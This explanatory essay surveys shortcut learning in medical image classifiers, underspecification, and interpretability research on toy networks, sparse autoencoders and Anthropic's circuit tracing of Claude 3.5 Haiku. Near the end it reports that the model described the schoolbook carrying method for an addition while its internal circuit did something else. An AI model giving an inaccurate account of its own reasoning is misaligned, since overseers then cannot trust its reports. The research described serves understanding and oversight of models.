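| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
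|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best score at the training hospitals had the worst score in Indiana. A developer who saw only the ordinary test results would have chosen it. This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, because real hospitals differ in many ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, for example, and its images were labeled as showing pneumonia even when a radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The lowest score, 0.641, has a confidence interval from 0.552 to 0.730.

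### COVID-19 detectors

During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that such teams had often taken all their positive images from one collection and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the two collections then predicts the label perfectly. Janizek said that a system can then "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology" (quoted in Allen School, 2021).

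DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They built a second data set from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, where they expected fewer differences between positive and negative images. Networks trained on either data set had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the same sources. On images from the other data set, the AUC fell to 0.76 in one direction and 0.70 in the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks lost about half or slightly more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a ready-made network, did not transfer better.

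To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers first used feature attribution, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the output. The scores were often high for the left-right markers and the edges of the picture. The researchers then edited images to test whether such features affected the output. In one test, they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The marker from the positive image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to almost one half (log odds of −13.86 and −0.01). Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size generally changed the output much less. The network also gave a higher estimate when the researchers moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images.

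The networks probably also used some real signs of disease. The researchers trained other networks to redraw negative images to resemble positive ones, and vice versa. The redrawn images differed from the originals in the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also in the markers and the brightness of the borders.

Testing at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam with an AUC of about 0.95 or more, even on images from a data set they were not trained on. If doctors at both hospitals X-rayed sicker patients from the front, for example, a network could use the beam direction as a shortcut and still score well at the second hospital.

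### Underspecification

Shortcuts are part of a more general problem, which is that equally accurate models can follow different rules, just as the functions that fit the staircase light data exactly disagree between the data points. Chance may determine which rule a network learns.

Suppose a model computes a·s + b·m, where s is 1 if the lungs show signs of disease and m is 1 if the X-ray carries a certain marker. It classifies the patient as ill if the result is above 0.5. In the training hospital, every ill patient has both the signs and the marker, and every healthy patient has neither. The loss then depends only on a + b, which should be 1, so gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount.

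| Starting values | Values after training | Result for an ill patient without the marker |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = 0.1 | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | 0.6, "ill" |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.3 | a = 0.4, b = 0.6 | 0.4, "healthy" |

Both models are perfect on any test set from the training hospital. At a hospital that uses the marker differently, the first still recognises ill patients who don't have the marker, but the second misses them. The models had the same design and data, and differed only in their starting values.

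Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google named this problem underspecification, because the data and the test do not specify which of the equally good models training should produce. They compared networks that differed only in the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training. The networks had nearly the same test accuracy but behaved differently when conditions changed.

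The COVID-19 study shows a similar pattern. Across repeated training runs, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.003 to 0.006 on images from the training sources and 0.04 to 0.05, around ten times as large, on images from the other data set. The random start cannot account for all of this variation, because the runs also divided the images differently into training and test sets. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers eventually audited hundreds of slightly different models, because randomness in training could have produced a range of them.

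A developer can train several copies of a model and check whether they disagree on unusual inputs. Disagreement is a useful warning, but if a shortcut is easier to learn than the real signs of disease, every copy may learn it and they may all agree.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Some predictive patterns stay hidden even from specialists who know they exist, unlike a marker in the corner of an X-ray, which anyone can see once it is pointed out. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The researchers treat race as a social category, and radiologists generally believe they cannot tell it from a scan. The networks had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, and at least 0.91 on chest X-rays from other hospitals.

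The researchers tested several explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, whereas the networks given the images exceeded 0.95. Removing the brightest parts of the images, which mostly show bone, made little difference.

The researchers also degraded the images, giving some networks only the broad shapes and others only the fine detail. With enough of the broad shapes removed, the researchers and radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, yet the networks remained accurate. Networks were usually almost as accurate with a ninth of the picture as with the whole, and they did better than chance even with images of four by four pixels. The researchers could not isolate the cue, which seems to be spread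 over the whole image and over both coarse and fine detail.

Networks may not predict race the same way in every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, but they predicted race less well, and the results did not carry over reliably to another hospital. The networks seemed to infer race from known differences between the groups of patients.

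Gichoya and colleagues write that medical networks "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that affect patients' health, but their experiments do not show this. They trained networks specifically to predict race, and they acknowledge that they did not establish new differences in accuracy between racial groups. Earlier studies had found such differences in networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. It is reasonable to suspect that those networks use the same hidden cue, but a network can have access to information without relying on it.

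Ordinary photographs also contain predictive patterns that people miss. In a 2019 experiment, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made changes to each training picture that were too small for people to notice but made an existing network assign the picture to another category. They then labelled the picture with that category, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. It must have learned patterns from the faint changes that also occur in ordinary photographs. Someone who inspected such a network for features like ears and whiskers would miss the patterns it uses.

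### Accurate predictions without a stated rule

A network can also learn a good rule that people cannot read. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists long struggled to predict the shape from the sequence until the network AlphaFold 2 made a major advance. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the most prominent example of neural networks that predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists traditionally favour. Its developers have released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. Researchers can check any of these by measuring the protein in a laboratory, so they can find out whether the network works without knowing its rule.

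King also describes an older program, BACON, which looked for constant ratios and products among measurements and expressed them as equations. It rediscovered several known scientific laws in a form a physicist could read. AlphaFold 2 solves a much harder problem, but it outputs a structure for each protein, not a general law of folding. King adds that such a predictor does not by itself form explanatory hypotheses or design experiments to test them.

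Some researchers hope to recover new knowledge by inspecting accurate networks. The company Prima Mente developed Pleiades, a network that analyses fragments of DNA in the blood, including the chemical tags that help to switch genes on and off. The trade publication GEN reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with a success rate of 89 per cent, or 97 per cent when combined with protein measurements.

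Prima Mente asked Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally, to find out what Pleiades had learned. In January 2026, Goodfire reported that its inspection had identified DNA fragment length as a possible new marker for Alzheimer's disease. To test this, its researchers trained a simple model on fragment lengths alone, which had an AUC of 0.78. Fragment length therefore carries information about who had the disease in these data, and a person can understand the model that uses it. But the result doesn't show how much Pleiades relies on fragment length, since a second model can find a pattern that the first doesn't use.

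It also leaves open whether the disease causes the difference. The mix of fragment lengths can depend on how long a blood sample waits in the laboratory, because dying blood cells release longer pieces of DNA. If a clinic handled samples from patients and healthy volunteers differently, fragment length could be a shortcut like the markers on the X-rays. Goodfire calls its test a pilot study and lists limited data, confounders and doubt about which signals would hold for new patients among the project's difficulties. Confirming the finding would require blood from new patients at other clinics, handled the same way for everyone and preferably tested by researchers with no stake in either company. The comparison should include people with other forms of dementia, because a useful marker for Alzheimer's has to distinguish it from those conditions.

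### How common such failures are

None of these studies estimates how often accurate models rely on the wrong thing. Researchers usually investigate a model because they already suspect a problem, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they saw how teams had combined their data. Papers about models that pass such a check are also less interesting. To estimate the frequency, researchers would need to test a representative sample of models in use under changed conditions, preferably with edited inputs as well as data from new places.

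Even then, it would be difficult to count how many models rely on shortcuts. Zech and colleagues made five comparisons between the training hospitals and other hospitals, not counting the experiment with adjusted disease rates, and found a clear drop in performance in three. A drop can come from differences in patients or labels, and a model whose performance doesn't drop may use a shortcut that works at both hospitals. The rate would also depend on the task. For example, a hospital creates a shortcut when it sends its sickest patients to one scanner instead of using the same scanner for everyone.

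The studies that edited inputs or varied the training data examined image classifiers from several years ago, and their results may not carry over to newer models. Training on images from many hospitals can break accidental links between a scanner and a disease, but larger networks may also find fainter cues. Even simple data can still contain information that a model's designers never meant to supply. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) found that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, which are routine measurements such as pulse and temperature. Finding out whether a current diagnostic model uses that information requires testing that model.

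## Small networks taken apart

The X-ray researchers had to infer from their networks' behaviour what the networks relied on, because nobody could list every cue in an image. Other researchers train tiny networks on arithmetic or logic. They know the correct rule in advance, can try every possible input, and can examine each neuron. If people can fully read any network, they should be able to read these.

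### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 is 1 because the count starts again after 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network to add pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 in the same way, with 113 in place of 12. For 55 + 71, the correct answer is 126 − 113 = 13.

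The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design used in language models. Its attention mechanism weighted information about the two numbers according to the numbers themselves, which let it multiply quantities. The output then passed through a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Going by the layer sizes, the network had roughly 226,000 parameters. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

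The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of further passes through the data. After about 10,000 passes, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late rise grokking. The learned function was then simple to state, since it matched modular addition on nearly every possible input, but nobody knew how the weights produced it.

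### The rule in angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number a into an angle, a × k × 360°/113, where k is a whole number. The first layer of weights stores the cosine and sine of this angle, so each number becomes a point on a circle. Adding the angles for two numbers gives the angle for the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

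The next layers combine the angles A and B of the two inputs using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

When we add 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, for example, A is 300° and B is 90°. The cosine and sine of A are 0.5 and −0.866, and those of B are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the angle of 1.

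The last layer gives each possible answer a score of cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The score is highest when C is the correct angle. In the example, the correct answer, 1, scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle and k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a small error could change the result. The network instead added up the scores for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14, an answer that is off by one scores only 0.71. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn of 113 steps, but it scores much lower for some of the other values of k. If all five scores count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

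### Tests by removal

The researchers had noticed that the network's weights and activity rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. This pattern suggested the trigonometric rule but did not prove it, so they tested the rule by removing parts of the computation. Deleting the waves for any of the five values of k from the output scores clearly raised the loss. Deleting all the other waves lowered it by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas, which raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

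In another test, they removed only the part of the neurons' activity that carries the cosines and sines of A + B for the five values. The loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

This account has stronger support than most claims about the inside of a network, but it has small gaps. The five cosines leave 5 per cent of the variance in the output scores unexplained, and 79 neurons did not fit a simple formula well.

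Knowing the rule, the researchers could look for it earlier in training. The network memorised the training pairs until about pass 1,400. The trigonometric circuit then grew gradually until about pass 9,400, while test accuracy hardly changed. Test accuracy rose in the final stage, when the network lost its memorised answers. The cause appears to be weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step and so favours the solution that needs smaller weights. The late rise did not happen without weight decay or a similar restraint.

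*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes later evidence for this explanation. Researchers who treated grokking as a competition between memorising and general circuits predicted two new effects and then observed them. A network that has learned a general rule can lose it if training continues on too few examples, and a network's accuracy on unseen examples can rise late but only partway.

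*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's change as a transition from "rote memorization to principled understanding". But the principle is narrow, since the network has no input for 113 or any larger number and cannot add with a different modulus.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks learn the same function but compute it differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. They call the rule described above the Clock. They found another rule, which they call the Pizza, in a network whose attention combines the two numbers in fixed proportions and so cannot multiply them.

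The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On a twelve-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, half the angle of the correct answer, 1. The numbers 5 and 8 also add up to 1, but their midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 195°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by finding that line. This requires only absolute values, and two ReLUs can compute each one.

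The rule fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre and produce weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. Its accuracy was 32.8 per cent when the researchers left it only one circle and 91.4 per cent when they left it three.

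This weakness helped the researchers identify the rule, because the Clock does not predict it. In the Pizza network, the score of the correct answer depended on how far apart the two inputs were. After the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variance in the output scores. The Clock formula still explained 75.4 per cent, even though this network does not follow the Clock. A researcher who had considered only the Clock might have taken that figure as evidence for it.

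Zhong and colleagues then varied how strongly attention could respond to the inputs. The networks tended to learn the Pizza at low settings and the Clock at high ones, with a fairly sharp change between them. Some networks may combine the two. But by a strict criterion, only 34.31 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, which the researchers left for later study.

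How different the two rules are depends on the level of description. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza networks approximate the same geometric map through different intermediate steps. Two angles specify a point on the surface of a doughnut, and addition maps that surface to a circle. This description covers both rules, but predicting which inputs produce weak scores still requires knowing which steps a network uses.

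### Two accounts of shuffling

Two teams disagreed about the same kind of network. A permutation is a reordering of items, such as a shuffle of five cards. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle, and the network's task is to output that single shuffle when given the other two. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible ordered pairs of shuffles.

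Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the first layer looks up the two matrices, the neurons multiply them, and the last layer compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices describe rotations.

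Their evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the network they studied most closely, two sets of matrices, one of four-by-four matrices and one of just the numbers 1 and −1, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output scores. The researchers could recover the matrix of the combined shuffle almost exactly from the neurons' activity. Removing the four-by-four part of that activity raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. Across 50 training runs, networks differed in which sets of matrices they used and how many.

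In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a network of the same design and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except for the one-by-one matrices 1 and −1. They concluded that most neurons check where individual cards go.

For example, one neuron helps to check whether two shuffles together move a card from place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place m, and the second moves the card in some place n to place 1. Together they move a card from place 5 to place 1 only if m and n are the same. The first shuffle contributes 2m − 6 to the neuron's sum and the second contributes 6 − 2n, so the total is 2(m − n), which is zero when m = n. Another neuron has the signs reversed, so the pair computes the distance between m and n, just as network A did with the two switches of the staircase light. With 25 such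 checks, one for each pair of places, a network can identify any shuffle of five cards.

Both accounts predict similar output scores. For the four-by-four matrices, Chughtai and colleagues predict that a candidate answer's score is the number of cards it puts in the right place, minus one. The correct shuffle scores 4, and one with two cards swapped scores 2. A network that checks the places of individual cards would favour the same candidates, so the evidence Chughtai and colleagues draw from the output scores supports both accounts.

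Stander and colleagues therefore looked for changes to the network that would distinguish the accounts. If pairs of neurons together compute a distance, replacing each ReLU with an absolute value should lower the loss, because each neuron could then compute the distance alone. They made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100 per cent, again as the place-checking account predicts.

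Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found a small set of points in the network that each matrix only rearranges. For five cards there can be five such points, so multiplying one of them by a matrix amounts to following a card from place to place. They argued that both earlier teams had seen part of this structure but neither had fully explained the networks.

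Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test of an explanation. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They wrote a program that uses their explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy in a third of the time it takes to try every input. For 45 per cent of their five-item networks, the guarantee was at least 95 per cent. For the rest, the explanation may be incomplete or the calculation too cautious. The earlier teams' explanations, used alone, gave no useful guarantee.

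*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyzes training mathematically to explain why such networks learn the basic matrix representations. Both sides had seen traces of these representations in the weights but disagreed about what the neurons do with them.

Chughtai and colleagues had tested their account by removing the parts they considered important, removing the parts they considered noise, and replacing neuron activity with the predicted matrices. The loss changed as they expected each time. Removing a part can show that the network needs it, but the result can fit two accounts that give that part different roles. Stander and colleagues found it hard to be confident in a mechanism even with a small network, a well-understood task and every possible input. They conclude that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until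 they have tested it thoroughly.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations of a single network pass the usual tests. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the rule for the staircase light. One way to state the rule is that the light is on if "one switch or the other is up, but not both". Another is that it is on if "the first is up and the second is not, or the second is up and the first is not". The two descriptions always agree about the light but involve different intermediate steps.

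One common strategy is to look for a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, and then interpret the circuit's neurons. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then assigned a logical operation such as "and" or "or" to each neuron wherever its activity allowed. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

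The alternative is to start with a sequence of logical steps and search for neurons that carry them out. To test a match, researchers replace the neurons' values with those produced by another input and check whether the output changes as it would if they carried out those steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two sequences by hand and found a total of 159 different ways to assign the steps to neurons that passed this test perfectly. All these explanations are of one network with fixed weights, so this ambiguity is in addition to the fact that many weight settings compute the same function.

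As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four tasks.

The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they locate the same steps in different neurons, and two circuits may differ by a single connection. Many of the 85 circuits might also fail a test that requires the parts left out of the circuit to have no effect. But even a few dissimilar explanations would show that the tests they did pass do not single out one explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single one out either.

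The experiments covered only small networks, and enumerating every circuit in a large one is impossible. As a partial check, the researchers trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Several explanations may serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but someone who wants to know how it reaches its answers needs a way to choose between them.

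### Several concepts in two dimensions

Interpreting neurons becomes harder still if a network uses the same neurons for several concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied a network small enough to show when this pays off. Its input x is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h = Wx, and then tries to restore the original:

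y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training lowers the squared difference between y and x. Each column of W gives one concept a direction in the compressed space. A two-dimensional space has room for only two directions at right angles, so a network that stores more than two concepts there must give some of them overlapping directions. Storing concepts this way is called superposition.

Suppose there are four concepts and two dimensions. The network could give two concepts a dimension each and always output the average strength of each of the others. Or it could store all four, with the first pointing right, the second left, the third up and the fourth down. If only the first is present, with strength 0.8, then h is (0.8, 0). Before ReLU, the four outputs are 0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, so the network restores the input exactly. But if the second is also present, with strength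 0.6, the two partly cancel, leaving h at (0.2, 0). The network then returns 0.2 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.6.

The better choice depends on how often opposite concepts occur together. The table gives the total expected squared error over the four concepts, assuming that each is present independently with the same probability and, when present, has a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Probability that a concept is present | Error when storing two concepts | Error when storing all four |
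|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.0067 |
| 0.01 | 0.0066 | 0.000067 |

The network does better to store only two of the four concepts if all of them are always present, but storing all four is much better if each is usually absent, because concepts stored in opposite directions are then rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues found the same tendency in trained networks. With five concepts and two dimensions, the networks stored only the two most important concepts when the inputs were dense. On sparser inputs they stored four in opposite pairs, and on still sparser ones they stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

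In the four-concept example, the first compressed number is positive for one concept and negative for another, so it has no single meaning. In one of Elhage and colleagues' models, some neurons responded to a single concept while others in the same layer were polysemantic, responding to several unrelated ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how concepts interfere more as the network packs more of them into the same space. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that when all concepts are equally important, a network can store some in overlapping directions and drop the rest.

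Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometric arrangements would. Researchers have had to test these expectations in large language models.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Researchers can also train a network to be easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so a person has fewer paths to trace.

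The team gave the models simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a comparable loss on general text. When the team instead deleted only the circuit, performance dropped severely. This shows that the full network depends on the circuit to do the task, which Méloux and colleagues' first strategy doesn't establish.

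Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller, but a model of a given size then predicts text less well. The 16-fold figure compares models of similar ability, so it does not include this loss. A larger model can recover some of the ability, but the team had not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The largest current language models have trillions of parameters.

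*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models one at a time, far more than in an ordinary language model used for comparison. The same weight can still contribute to several circuits and do something different in each. In Méloux and colleagues' analysis, the number of competing interpretations grows exponentially with circuit size, so smaller circuits should have fewer, but even their smallest networks seldom had only one.

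## Attempts to read large networks

Researchers who study a network trained on modular addition know which rule to look for. Nobody knows such a rule for a language model, so most studies of large networks aim for less than a full account. Some label a neuron, for example as "fires on mentions of Colorado". Others trace a circuit, showing how particular neurons led to one particular output. Stating the whole learned function, well enough to predict the model's output on new inputs, is a much larger claim. The best-known numerical results nearly all concern labels, and each study judged them by its own standard.

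### The cat-and-car neuron

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined InceptionV1, an image classifier, by looking at the pictures that activated each neuron most. Many neurons had an obvious subject, such as curves or dogs' heads. Another "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. The researchers called neurons like this one polysemantic.

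They also found a circuit that seemed to show how the mixing happens. One layer of InceptionV1 had a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spread the car signal across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers interpreted this as superposition, which Elhage and colleagues later reproduced in toy models.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates how many concepts a network could store by sharing neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them stores no more concepts than using one neuron for each, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

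*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose "cat" raises two neurons equally, while "car" raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere. The network has as many neurons as concepts, but the concepts' directions don't line up with individual neurons.

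### Scoring the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Three years later, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling by applying GPT-4 to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received excerpts of text with the neuron's activity at each token and wrote a short explanation. Using only that explanation, it then predicted the neuron's activity on other excerpts. Each explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

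The team's most generous measure included excerpts on which the neuron was especially active. By that measure, 1.7 per cent of the neurons, about 5,200, scored above 0.7. On random excerpts alone, only 0.2 per cent did. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half the variance, since 0.7² is 0.49.

A low score may result from the neuron itself, a poor explanation or poor guesses based on that explanation. If GPT-4 overlooks what is common to the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, the neuron scores low even though a better reader could have labelled it. At the time, though, many researchers concluded that single neurons were the wrong thing to read.

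### Sparse autoencoders

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, therefore looked for a better unit. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's activity as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. If h is the list of neuron activities, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Eh + b) and ĥ = Df + c.

The list f has one number for each dictionary item, usually many more than there are neurons. Each column of D is an item's direction, with length 1, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h. Training lowers

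|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first part rewards an accurate copy and the second charges for every active item, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them.

In the toy model that stored four concepts in two dimensions, an autoencoder whose dictionary contains the directions right, left, up and down would describe the compressed activity (0.8, 0) as one active item, "right". The penalty λf makes this item slightly too weak. If f is the strength given to "right", the loss along this direction is (0.8 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 0.8 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the autoencoder gives 0.75. The autoencoder also can't recover information that the network has lost. When "right" has a strength of 0.8 and "left" 0.6, they partly cancel to leave the activity (0.2, 0), and the autoencoder gives a faint "right" and no "left".

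Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in its hidden layer, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 items most closely. Some items responded to specific kinds of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A human rater scored neurons and items on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it, while the median dictionary item scored 12. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million items. One item represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

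### Why the dictionaries disappointed

By 2025, researchers had several reasons to doubt that the dictionaries listed the network's own concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Two dictionaries of 131,072 items, trained on a language model with eight billion parameters, shared only about 30 per cent of their items. The network's activity therefore does not determine a unique dictionary.

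The penalty on active items can also make labels inaccurate. Suppose a network has one direction for "begins with S" and another, at right angles, for the word "short". When the word appears, both are present with strength 1, so a dictionary with these two directions incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an item halfway between them can rebuild the same activity using that item alone, at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the halfway item. The item labelled "begins with S" then stays inactive on "short", although it responds to most other words that start with S. David Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in trained autoencoders in 2024 and named them feature absorption. A person who checked the label only on texts where the item was active would miss these gaps.

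The autoencoders' copies of network activity were also imperfect. In 2024, an OpenAI team replaced part of GPT-4's activity with a copy made by an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million items. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the copy evidently left out information that mattered for prediction.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported perhaps the most damaging result for sparse autoencoders. A linear classifier trained directly on the model's activity detected harmful intent in users' messages better than dictionary items did, especially in kinds of messages that were absent from training. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The result removed one of the main ways to show that the dictionaries had found something other methods would miss. The items may still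 be meaningful, since a readable description may be useful without being the best detector.

### Following one addition

Even a correct label does not show how a network reaches its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the chains of steps inside the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained dictionaries to reproduce the hidden layers' outputs from their inputs, then replaced those layers with the dictionaries. For each prompt, a program calculated how much each active item contributed to later items and to the answer. The researchers removed weak connections, grouped similar items by hand, and tested the resulting diagram by suppressing items in the original model.

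When the model added 36 and 59, the diagram showed two main paths working in parallel. One estimated the sum from approximate values of the two numbers. The other used only their last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the first path narrowed the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 would be the only possible answer, because any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5.

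The researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer. The model's reply gave the method taught at school, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over to the tens. They saw no sign of that method in the diagram. The model had presumably learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations, and had separately learned to add because doing so helped it predict the next token. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's account of its steps instead of tracing them.

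The item for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts without a plus sign. In some, the model had to predict the year of a journal issue, which it could get by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. Someone who had labelled the item from arithmetic exercises alone would not have expected this.

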